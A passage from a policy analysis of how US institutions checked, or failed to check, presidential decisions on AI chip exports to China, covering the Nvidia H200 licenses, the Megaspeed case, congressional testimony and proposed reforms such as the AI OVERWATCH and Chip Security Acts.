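| Conflict-of-interest law | 18 U.S.C. §§ 202 and 208 | Yes, for most officials | Did not apply to Trump |
| Court review | Limited by 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) | Rarely | Played no visible part |
| Lobbying disclosure | 2 U.S.C. §§ 1601–1614 | No | Missed Huang's own contacts |
| Congress's access to license records | 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h) | No | Worked, but late |
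| Sworn testimony | 2 U.S.C. § 192 | No | Worked in part |
| Records law | 44 U.S.C. §§ 2201–2209 | No | Weak |
| Inspectors general | 5 U.S.C. §§ 401–424 | No | Played no visible part |
| Nvidia's board | Delaware corporate law | Only Nvidia's own conduct | Mostly gave way |
| The press | First Amendment | No | Worked, with some errors |

### Objections inside the government

Interagency review could not stop the H200 sales, because Trump had promised them before the departments considered the applications under the new policy. The review may have reduced the quantities, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell. But according to Stanciuc, The Information reported that BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler had some exports approved over the departments' objections. If so, the departments had less say over individual buyers.

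The public knows less about how officials settled the conditions. Bardella (2026), in *THE AGENDA*, reviews the sworn testimony of Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. He writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Kessler in charge of the H200 terms, Kessler sent Nvidia about ten pages of them, and the company's lawyer rejected them as unworkable. Bardella used to advise the House Oversight Committee and wants Congress to investigate further, so he isn't neutral. Exporters often argue over conditions, and without the draft, outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia got rid of an important protection or an impractical one.

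Teter also testified that Nvidia had not checked on any H200s in China after delivery. The Commerce Department has the power to make such checks itself under section 4820 of the U.S. Code (*Enforcement*), but in practice its inspectors need Beijing's cooperation. Few H200s reached China, so the lack of checks may have done little harm so far.

Cabinet members have no legal veto over the president. Marco Rubio and others succeeded on Blackwell because they reached Trump before he had promised anything. On Megaspeed, most of the national security cabinet agreed but still needed more than six months to get a result.

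The effect of intelligence warnings also depends on how the president responds. YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026) reported that officials told Trump in October 2025 that a businesswoman close to Huang was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and that he chose not to act. That would have been about two months before he approved the H200. YAC News is a small activist outlet, and Axios, which had six high-level sources, described a classified memo from May 2026 but no earlier briefing. *Trump leaves Nvidia CEO twisting in legal jeopardy with sudden rug pull* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Huang has said he does not believe the woman was a spy and that China calls the claim groundless.

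### The bans on license fees and export taxes

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application (U.S. Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2018, section 4815). The Constitution's Export Clause goes further: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

The Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters for a service if the charge roughly matches what they use. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor tax on exports because the tax was based on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of port use. The 15 percent that Trump wanted on the H20 was also based on the value of the goods, and it didn't pay for any service to Nvidia.

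Both bans held for the H20 because Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, was willing to tell officials that the company would not pay. By his account it never did, and no judge had to enforce the law. He also testified that Nvidia disclosed the administration's expectation of payment in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so investors could read about it long before Congress questioned him.

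For the H200, the government used an import tariff instead, which it could reasonably defend in court. The importer owes the money when the chips enter the country, and courts have given presidents wide latitude over tariffs justified on national security grounds.

A challenger would point out that the tariff applies to chips that leave for China but exempts those that stay in the United States. Chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China would not be "exported from any State", so the Export Clause would not protect them. By requiring a laboratory test in the United States, BIS may have brought the chips under the clause. Customs law also normally refunds nearly all of the duty when an importer sends goods abroad unused, so the tariff raises money on these chips only if the government withholds the refund. According to Bardella, Teter said the stated reason for the H200 charge was that more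 money should go to the Treasury. That would help a challenger argue that the tariff was a tax on exports, even though the government justified it on security grounds.

An importer that paid the tariff could bring such a case, but Nvidia had little reason to because Huang had accepted the 25 percent. So the bans protected Nvidia from an unwanted charge but left the public unprotected when both sides wanted a deal.

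### Conflicts of interest

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch officials from taking a substantial part in matters that affect their own finances or those of their spouse or minor children. Ethics rules exempt small holdings, but an official with more than $15,000 of Nvidia shares would generally have to stay out of a decision on Nvidia's license. The law applies to Lutnick and Kessler, but section 202 exempts the president and vice president.

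The exemption matters because, according to YAC News, Trump's accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares on January 6, 2026, a week before BIS published the H200 rule. His representatives said independent managers with sole authority over trading made the purchases. Federal law requires the president to report such trades within 45 days, in ranges of value. His report would be much better evidence of the date and amount than YAC News's account.

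Even if the account is right, it is weak evidence of trading on secret information. Trump had announced the H200 sales four weeks earlier, so investors were waiting only for the terms. If Nvidia's shares had risen 4 percent, as they did after the H20 news in July 2025, a $1 million holding would have gained $40,000. Insider trading law applies to the president, but managers who acted without his knowledge would not have been using his information.

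The conflict of interest remains regardless of who chose the shares, because Trump can read about his purchases in his own disclosures and then decide what Nvidia may sell. An official who puts assets in a qualified blind trust, by contrast, doesn't know what it holds.

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause bars federal officeholders from accepting a present or payment from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without the consent of Congress. Critics of the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial could try to invoke it, but they would have to show that buying shares in a family business counts as a payment to the president and that the buyers were acting for the Emirati state. They would have little court precedent to rely on. The Supreme Court dismissed the lawsuits over foreign payments to Trump's hotels as moot in January 2021 because he had left office.

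Bribery law covers the president, but prosecutors would need to prove an exchange, and nobody has produced evidence of one. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States* also gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, which probably include many decisions on export policy.

### What the courts can review

In most areas of regulation, someone who thinks an agency has acted unreasonably can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821(a) of ECRA exempts export controls from the provisions that allow such suits, with narrow exceptions for some penalty cases. Courts can still hear claims that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the statute.

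Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. The judges held that the company could not challenge the listing on the ordinary grounds for review and had not shown a clear violation of the statute.

An approval is even harder to challenge. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of its own, and a citizen who worries that the H200 will help the Chinese military doesn't have one. Outsiders may not learn that a license exists, because ECRA also exempts license records from the Freedom of Information Act. Exporters are the companies best placed to sue, and they are unlikely to object to an approval.

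### What lobbying reports leave out

Huang falls well short of the Lobbying Disclosure Act's threshold, which is a fifth of his working time. In a quarter with 65 working days, he would have to spend 13 full days lobbying, including preparation, to reach it. He testified that he spoke with Trump a handful of times in a year.

Because Nvidia has registered lobbyists, it must estimate its total lobbying spending in quarterly reports, including the time of executives who are not lobbyists. Huang's calls could therefore add a little to the total without his name appearing. The reports also don't show which officials the lobbyists spoke to or what they asked for.

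Huang has also been a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology since March 2026. Under the act, what members say as part of such a committee's work is not lobbying. A private call about Nvidia's license would not qualify as committee work, but outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart. Michael Armstrong of Hughes had a similar double role when he chaired President Clinton's export council.

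Companies with registered lobbyists must also report certain payments twice a year, including those to organizations that a senior official controls or designates. It is debatable whether this rule covers Nvidia's $25 million donation for the White House ballroom, which went through an independent nonprofit at the request of someone acting for the White House. According to Bardella, Teter said he had heard about the donation from Nvidia's government affairs team and didn't know that the White House had asked for it.

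### Publishing the license records

ECRA keeps license applications secret to protect companies' business information, but the commerce secretary may release them if he finds that doing so is in the national interest. Under section 4820(h), Commerce must also give the records to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if its chairman or senior minority member asks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could therefore request the H200 files without Republican support.

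The rule on publication is stricter. A committee or its members may not disclose confidential records "unless the full committee determines" that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. When Brian Mast published the Nvidia and AMD records on November 19, 2026, he cited "his authorities" under ECRA. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) does not mention a committee vote. The committee may have voted without announcing it. If it did not, Mast seems to have used a power that belongs to the whole committee, though courts are generally reluctant to intervene in how Congress handles its own papers.

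The release was still one of the most useful disclosures because it named buyers, including two companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and gave quantities that outsiders could compare with the rule. Mast also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales, though this does not establish that those intermediaries smuggled anything.

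The tables are dated May 11, but Mast published them more than six months later, two days after Nvidia told investors it was no longer selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. If he had released them in the spring, members of Congress could have objected to particular buyers while the licenses were still new.

Congress should soon have another source of information, the export control report that section 4824 of the U.S. Code requires from the commerce secretary by December 31 each year. The report due at the end of 2026 should cover the fiscal year in which BIS approved the H200s. It must summarize approvals for "proscribed persons", but Commerce could leave out Alibaba and Tencent because the Pentagon's list doesn't prohibit exports to them.

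### Sworn testimony

Congress can subpoena witnesses, and anyone who defies a subpoena commits a crime under 2 U.S.C. § 192. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat is weaker when the witness is on good terms with the president. Edwards cited a Politico report that the lawmakers who questioned Huang on December 1 could have subpoenaed him immediately.

Huang's testimony gave the committees a first-hand account of his bargaining with Trump, and Teter also described those talks under oath. The committees learned much less about Megaspeed. Huang had 27 days to prepare, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), yet said he did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why it had stopped selling to the company. The committee's Republican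 majority chose these examples to embarrass him, but Nvidia's files should contain all of this information, so the committees could get better answers by demanding the documents.

The committees also learned more by questioning a second witness, Teter, who testified the next day for more than nine hours. According to Bardella, Teter said that Huang and two other executives had directed a call with Megaspeed's lawyer, after which Teter phoned Kessler. Huang had told the committees that he discussed Megaspeed with Teter but could not recall the details. The two accounts are compatible, but Teter's gives investigators a specific call to ask about. Teter also agreed to provide Nvidia's data from checks on Megaspeed's chips, and admitted that Nvidia did not know the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold.

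### Executive privilege

The White House already had a legal argument for keeping Huang from describing his talks with Trump. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from August, concludes that executive privilege can cover the president's communications with people outside the government if they are confidential, relate to his official decisions, and involve or reflect communications with him or his direct advisers.

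Huang's calls about chips might qualify, since they concerned official decisions and he usually took them alone. But a chief executive asking to sell his own product is arguably a petitioner, and a court might not treat him as an adviser. Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who once worked in the office, doubts that courts will accept its theory, Edwards reported. Even the opinion would still allow Congress to demand information that is "demonstrably critical", according to Raw Story's *Trump aides quietly prepping untested tactics as Dem clash nears 'uncharted territory'* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article.

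Trump did not assert the privilege, although Mast had expected Huang to raise it. White House lawyers only asked Huang to be careful about what he disclosed, which a White House official called routine advice, according to The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang received White House guidance ahead of congressional testimony* (2026). Huang had spoken with Trump shortly before the interview but said they had not discussed his testimony.

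Teter's lawyers also received a White House instruction about privilege. Gooding reported that Teter had not read it and said it did not restrict his answers. Nvidia's lawyers declined to tell the committees who had sent it or what authority it cited.

The committees missed out on more information because Huang said he didn't remember than because of privilege claims. Privilege could become the bigger obstacle after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when Trump will have less reason to cooperate. On November 20, 2026, he ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work for the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House considers privileged. Many technology companies have federal contracts, so the order could affect far more companies than Nvidia.

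### Deleted messages

The Presidential Records Act makes the president's official records public property and requires him to document his decisions adequately. If he or his staff use a personal account for official business, section 2209 requires them to copy the message to an official account within 20 days. Lutnick has a similar duty under the Federal Records Act. The government should therefore have any texts about chip sales that Huang exchanged with them, even if Huang deleted his copies.

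The law has two large gaps. A telephone call leaves no record of its content unless someone takes notes, and Huang and Trump mostly talked by phone. Courts also do little to enforce the law against a sitting president. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), a federal appeals court held that private parties could not sue over whether a president was complying with the law.

Raw Story reported that the White House counsel's office had advised political appointees to think twice before putting anything in writing. A former official described the message as "Don't give them a reason to find anything." Lawyers in every administration give some version of this advice, but if officials follow it, even a complete archive will contain less.

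Huang is a private citizen and may generally delete his messages, but deleting them to obstruct a federal investigation or congressional inquiry is a crime. Mollman reported that Huang says he deletes them routinely, so the timing matters. BIS asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia had reason to preserve anything relevant from then on. Nobody has shown that Huang destroyed evidence.

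Part 762 of BIS's regulations may also apply, since it requires exporters to keep correspondence about their export transactions for five years. The rule would probably cover a text to Lutnick about a particular shipment, but might not cover one about general policy.

### Inspectors general and auditors

The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine whether Lutnick or Kessler interfered with licensing or the Megaspeed case. The inspector general can demand the department's documents and report to Congress, but can't overturn a license.

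Inspectors general are less secure than they used to be. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 across the government without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not order the government to reinstate the eight who had sued. An inspector general who investigates a cabinet member now has to consider that the president can break the notice rule with few consequences. No inspector general appears in the main public accounts of the chip decisions.

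The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president can't dismiss its staff. ECRA bars Commerce from withholding license records from the office. Its auditors could review the H200 decision as they reviewed Clinton's decision on supercomputers in 1998, when they found that his administration had not properly studied the military risks. A review would take months, and the auditors can't publish confidential license information themselves.

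### Nvidia's board

Nvidia's directors can control how the company tries to influence export policy, though they can't approve or block the policy itself. Under Delaware law, they must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders and watch for serious legal risks. These duties give them little reason to object to personal access, because shareholders benefit if a phone call from Huang helps open a $100 billion market.

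Nvidia's board chose the top tier of ballroom donations while the company was asking for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China. It did more after the Megaspeed scandal broke, setting up a national security committee and hiring the law firm Wachtell to examine Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, and whether she had worked with any Chinese government agency. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on China, has questioned whether an investigation the board commissioned can be independent.

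On November 22, while the directors were deciding whether Huang was fit to lead Nvidia, Trump urged them to rehire him. They did so the next day. It isn't clear whether Wachtell had reported its findings by then. The directors may have judged that Nvidia needed Huang whatever Trump thought, but they decided under pressure from a president who controls much of the company's foreign business.

### The press

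Reporters had no power to demand documents or testimony, but they prompted much of what Congress and Nvidia later did. The New York Times reported on Megaspeed in October 2025, while the investigation was still confidential. According to Bardella, Teter learned of Jensen Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang from the Financial Times. A company's senior lawyer would normally expect to hear about a possible security problem internally.

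The press may also have corrected a mistake in the licensing process. Century Litong, a Chinese company, appeared on a list of H200 recipients. Teter said he had not known of its reported ties to the defense industry and believed Nvidia had blocked the company after news reports. If he is right, Nvidia acted only after journalists raised a concern about a buyer that BIS was supposed to screen.

Press coverage probably helped end the delay over Megaspeed too. Commerce listed the company within weeks of Axios and other outlets describing the dispute in November. The officials who wanted the listing were also pressing Trump directly, so the coverage may only have sped up a decision they had already won on November 5.

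Journalists depend heavily on leaks from officials who have their own aims. Early reports can also keep circulating when the facts no longer support them, as with the popular story that a dinner saved the H20 in April 2025. Readers could check the H200 reporting much better after Mast published the license records and Huang and Teter testified.

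## What reforms are proposed, and what would they cost?

By early December 2026, Congress was close to limiting the president's control over AI chip exports. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to add three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on military policy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they were waiting for Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who agreed on December 3, shortly before he questioned Jensen Huang in public. *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Trump's help in getting Huang reinstated had infuriated lawmakers in both parties, who called for tighter controls.

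| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and let Congress review other advanced chip sales | In the planned NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | In the planned NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China | In the planned NDAA |
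| Remote Access Security Act | Put controls on renting chips over the internet into ECRA | Passed by the House in January; related language in the planned NDAA |
| GAIN AI Act | Let American customers buy scarce chips before Chinese ones | Dropped from the NDAA in 2025 |

The leaders had not yet released the final text. The NDAA could also fail over other issues. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its version by only 216 to 212 in July, and that the Senate fell short of the votes it needed to begin debate. Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks' office. But Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and in January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of one.

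### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act 11 days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described it as oversight similar to that for arms sales. Mast offered a detailed version in June 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

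The June text bars BIS from licensing the strongest chips for any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. For existing chips, the ban starts at a total processing performance of 21,000, which is above the H200's 15,840 and below the Blackwell B200's roughly 36,000. For chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, it starts at 4,800 or lower, depending on the design. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that fell just within American limits, and the lower threshold would make that much harder.

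BIS could still license the H200, but it would first have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed license, then wait 30 days, or 60 in the summer. This wait would be in addition to the 90 days that the executive branch may take. Congress could stop the sale during the wait by enacting a joint resolution, which would need either the president's signature or a vote by both chambers to override a veto.

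BIS would also have to certify several things about each sale, and these certifications might restrict sales more than the threat of a vote. One is that the government has no information that the buyer supports the Chinese military, which BIS could hardly certify for Alibaba or Tencent while both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Another is that the sale won't harm America's lead over China in installed computing power. Taken literally, this rules out almost any sale, since every chip sent to China narrows the lead a little. An administration that wanted to sell would read the requirement more loosely, and the text sets no penalty for a doubtful certification.

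The June text would cancel existing licenses for covered chips, including those for most or all of the roughly 880,000 chips BIS had approved by May. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until two weeks after the commerce secretary sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the secretary could end the freeze within weeks or prolong it by not finishing the strategy.

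Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. It has the same notice and waiting period but no joint-resolution clause. Faisal reported that the version for the NDAA would give Congress 30 days to block a license.

### How often Congress has blocked an arms sale

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, argued that the bill would follow the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. That year's Arms Export Control Act required the president to notify Congress of large sales, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close allies. At first, Congress could block a sale by majority votes in both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes were unconstitutional, and Congress switched to joint resolutions.

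Congress has never blocked an arms sale with one of these joint resolutions. It came closest in 1986, when it passed a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Ronald Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes. His administration had already skipped the waiting period for those sales by declaring an emergency.

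Congress has still changed or delayed some sales. After both chambers rejected the 1986 package, Reagan dropped its Stinger antiaircraft missiles to win enough votes to sustain his veto. The State Department customarily shows planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before the formal notice, and they can ask it to wait. Senators used this custom to delay F-16 fighters for Turkey until Turkey approved Sweden's NATO membership in January 2024. But the custom isn't binding, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with about $7 billion in arms for Israel over the objection of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee.

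Mast's June text is weaker than the arms law in one way. The arms law lets a single senator force a vote on whether to take up a resolution of disapproval, even if Senate leaders oppose it. The June text has no such procedure. It also requires Congress to enact the resolution within the 30 days. Because the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, both chambers would have to pass the resolution in a little over two weeks to leave time for an override. The June text is stronger in another way, because it has no emergency exception.

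The record on arms sales suggests that Congress would rarely, if ever, block a chip sale that the president wanted. The notice would still be useful, because the committees would learn who the buyers were while they could still object. In 2026 Mast published the H200 license records six months after the date on them.

### Tracking chips and restricting rentals

Huang told senators on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is meant to find such chips. As drafted, it allows inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

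A location check can work by timing a reply. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a coded message to a chip, which signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be very far away:

- 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 kilometers per millisecond = 1,000 kilometers at most

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the answer down but can't speed it up enough to hide the distance, unless someone extracts the secret key from the chip. If the chip is offline and doesn't answer, inspectors have a reason to visit.

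The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But on November 30 the company announced that it would require many cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track chips for government audits, so some form of tracking seems practical.

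Tracking would have helped in the Megaspeed investigation, which was partly about where the chips were, but it wouldn't have shown who was renting them. BIS has required licenses for many such rentals since November 2026, but a later administration could repeal that rule as easily as Trump's repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. A statute would last longer and be harder to challenge in court. The current rule relies on ECRA, which was written mainly for goods that cross a border, so a cloud company could argue that renting out a chip isn't an export.

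Both measures would burden honest customers. Cloud companies would have to collect more information about their users, and foreign buyers might worry about what other data the tracking software sends. China has already raised similar concerns about the H20.

### American customers first

The GAIN AI Act was meant to address scarcity by barring chipmakers from selling to China or other adversaries while American customers were waiting, according to supporters cited in Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The Senate included it in the NDAA in October 2025, but the final version left it out. An article from The Hill, reposted by spiegelstuff (2025), said the White House had reportedly resisted it. Banks told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

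The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority in buying chips. That would have involved the government in decisions about which customers Nvidia supplies first, and a large cloud company might have claimed chips it didn't urgently need in order to keep them from a foreign rival. Part of the idea survives in two other measures. BIS's January 2026 rule requires sellers to show that exports won't reduce American supply, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to certify this to Congress. Both leave the government to judge whether there is a shortage instead of giving American customers priority.

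### What the bills would cost companies

The ban on Blackwell sales would cost Nvidia little at first, because it doesn't sell Blackwell to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there. Faisal reported that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the latest quarter. The June text would spare some of these sales because it exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers. The larger cost would be losing the chance to compete in a market that Huang put at about $100 billion a year. If he is right about Huawei, some of those customers won't come back when the ban ends.

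The MATCH Act could cost ASML more, since China accounts for about a fifth of the Dutch company's expected revenue in 2026. Allies would have 150 days to match American controls. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing certain machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. The bill has less to do with personal access, but it would make it harder for China to replace the chips Congress wants to withhold.

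In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued for leaving out the chip provisions to protect the industry. His warning recalls the satellite rule, under which American manufacturers lost sales to allies. But Mast's June text restricts sales to China and a few other countries. It would let approved American companies send chips to data centers in most of the world without individual licenses if they kept control of the chips and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. The exemption would benefit large American cloud companies more than their foreign competitors.

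### Publishing meetings and recording calls

None of the three bills would require Huang or Trump to disclose a phone call. Congress could address the problem more directly by requiring companies and officials to record their contacts with each other.

In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British prime minister on ethics, recommended that government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organizations every month. Departments have published these lists every three months since 2010, giving the date, the organization and a short description of the subject. Journalists use the lists to see which companies meet ministers most often, but the committee found that they were often late and vague. The lists also miss informal contacts. In 2020 the former prime minister David Cameron messaged ministers and officials on behalf of Greensill Capital,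 a finance company that wanted access to a pandemic loan program. The Treasury turned Greensill down. The public learned of the messages in 2021, mainly from the press, after the company collapsed.

The European Commission also publishes records of its leaders' meetings with lobbyists, but it had a similar problem with text messages. In 2022 the New York Times asked for texts between the commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, from the period when the European Union was buying vaccines. The commission said it didn't have them. In May 2025 a European court ruled that the commission had not given a credible explanation for why it didn't.

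White House visitor logs had gaps even when they were public. In 2010 lobbyists told the New York Times that President Barack Obama's staff sometimes met them at a nearby coffee shop, which kept their names off the logs. Congress may also have trouble forcing a president to publish the logs. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act didn't cover most of them, partly to avoid a constitutional conflict.

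It would be easier to put the duty on companies that apply for licenses. In many Federal Communications Commission proceedings, anyone who speaks privately to the officials deciding a matter must already file a summary within two business days, which the commission publishes. If BIS had had a similar rule covering the president and cabinet, Nvidia would have had to report what Huang asked for on December 3, 2025, before anyone knew that Trump would approve the H200. BIS could enforce the rule by refusing or revoking licenses. Companies might write summaries too vague to be useful, as the commission found with its own rule, so BIS would have to specify what the summaries must contain.

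To help with deleted messages, BIS could extend its existing rule on keeping correspondence to any contact with senior officials about export policy. Banks and brokers have been subject to stricter rules for decades. Since 2021 American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep employees' texts about business, including Cantor Fitzgerald, which Howard Lutnick ran at the time. The fines suggest that firms can afford to keep the messages but often don't until regulators enforce the rule.

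The main objection is that people speak less frankly when someone will publish what they say. An executive might also reveal American negotiating positions to China. BIS could delay publication by a few months and give the summaries to congressional committees immediately.

### Written reasons, recusal and donations

BIS doesn't have to explain publicly why it overruled a department that opposed a license. Britain's rules on government spending are a useful model. If a department's top civil servant thinks a payment is improper or poor value, the minister can proceed only by giving a written order, which the department normally publishes. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's top civil servant, objected to a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity whose founder was well known to several prime ministers. Two ministers ordered him to pay it. The charity closed that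 August, and Parliament could easily establish who had approved the grant and what advice they had overruled.

The written order didn't stop the grant, and a similar rule probably wouldn't have stopped the H200 sales. But such a rule would have shown whether Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, approved exports over other departments' objections, as The Information's sources said he did. Mast's bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would send Congress BIS's analysis and any alternative assessment by the director of national intelligence. It should also require BIS to include objections from the Defense or State Departments, which the current text doesn't do.

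A rule about overruling objections would have helped less in the Megaspeed case, where the complaint was that Commerce did nothing. For such cases, Congress could require Commerce either to list a company within 30 days of a request from most of the reviewing departments or to explain its refusal in writing.

Congress could also extend the recusal rules beyond financial conflicts. A cabinet secretary who arranges for a company's chief executive to see the president might have to leave decisions on that company's licenses to another official. Under such a rule, Lutnick could have helped Huang reach Trump or overseen Nvidia's applications, but not both. But a commerce secretary is supposed to promote American business, so a broad rule would keep the secretary out of many important cases. If a deputy took over those cases, that deputy may not be very independent of the secretary, to whom he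 or she owes the job.

Federal contractors may not give money to federal candidates or parties while they are negotiating or carrying out a contract. Congress could apply a similar ban to companies with pending export licenses and extend it to donations for projects that the president sponsors. Such a ban would have covered Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom. It would also stop donations from companies with routine applications, unless Congress limited the ban to the most sensitive goods.

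| Reform | Failure it addresses | Likely effect in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and certifications to Congress | H200 approvals | Earlier objections, and trouble approving Alibaba and Tencent |
| Ban on the strongest chips | A future Blackwell deal | Trump could not approve it alone |
| Location checks | Megaspeed | Earlier evidence of where the chips were |
| Rental controls in law | Chinese use of chips in Southeast Asia | An earlier end to the legal gap |
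| American customers first | Exports during a shortage | Small, since China received few H200s |
| Reports of private contacts | Huang's talks with Trump | A record of his requests |
| Message retention | Huang's deleted texts | Better evidence for investigators |
| Written reasons | Reported overruling of objections | Clear responsibility, but probably the same decision |
| Wider recusal | Lutnick's help for Huang | Another official would judge Nvidia's licenses |
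| Ban on applicants' donations | The ballroom gift | No gift while Nvidia sought approval |

### The case for leaving the decision to the president

Unlike Kessler and the licensing staff, a president has to answer to voters. If selling the H200 was a mistake, the public knows that Trump made it. This is a good argument for letting him decide in the open, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because voters can't judge decisions they don't know about, such as the reported approvals of action on Megaspeed that came to nothing. An election also combines hundreds of issues. In a Reagan Institute survey published on December 3, 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Members of Congress are elected too, and a president in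 his second term will not face the voters again.

Only a president can easily trade chips for something outside BIS's responsibility, such as rare earth magnets. The H20 may have been part of such a trade in 2025. A fixed ban on Blackwell sales would take away something Trump could offer Xi Jinping, but it would also let him refuse a request by pointing to the law. Kissinger's memo to President Ford about the French computer shows that a president can use an export in diplomacy and still get written advice first. Nobody has shown what China gave in return for the H200.

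Speed is a stronger argument for involving the president, who can settle a dispute between departments in an afternoon. BIS is short of staff, exporters complain of long waits, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would add at least a month to each covered sale. But the H200 sales weren't urgent, and the president's involvement in the Megaspeed case didn't produce a quick result. Hiring more licensing officers would help every exporter, not only those that can reach the president. Congress could allow a sale to skip the wait in an emergency, though Trump's use of the arms sale exception in 2019 is a reason to define "emergency" narrowly.

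Presidents also need to hear from the industry. Huang knows more than almost anyone in government about what Chinese customers want and how quickly Huawei is improving. He should be able to explain this to Trump, and none of these reforms would prevent it. But he also has a financial stake in what Trump decides, and he testified that he had never received a defense briefing. If officials from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies attended the meetings or could read a summary, they could tell the president what Huang left out.

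Companies can capture the agencies that regulate them. The Defense Department sent the attorney general AT&T's own arguments in 1953, and Commerce has often put exports ahead of security. Moving every decision from Trump to Lutnick would therefore achieve little. Requiring several departments to agree makes capture harder, because a company has to win over officials with different jobs, but it also slows each decision. Congress is also open to lobbying. Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025 with the White House's support.
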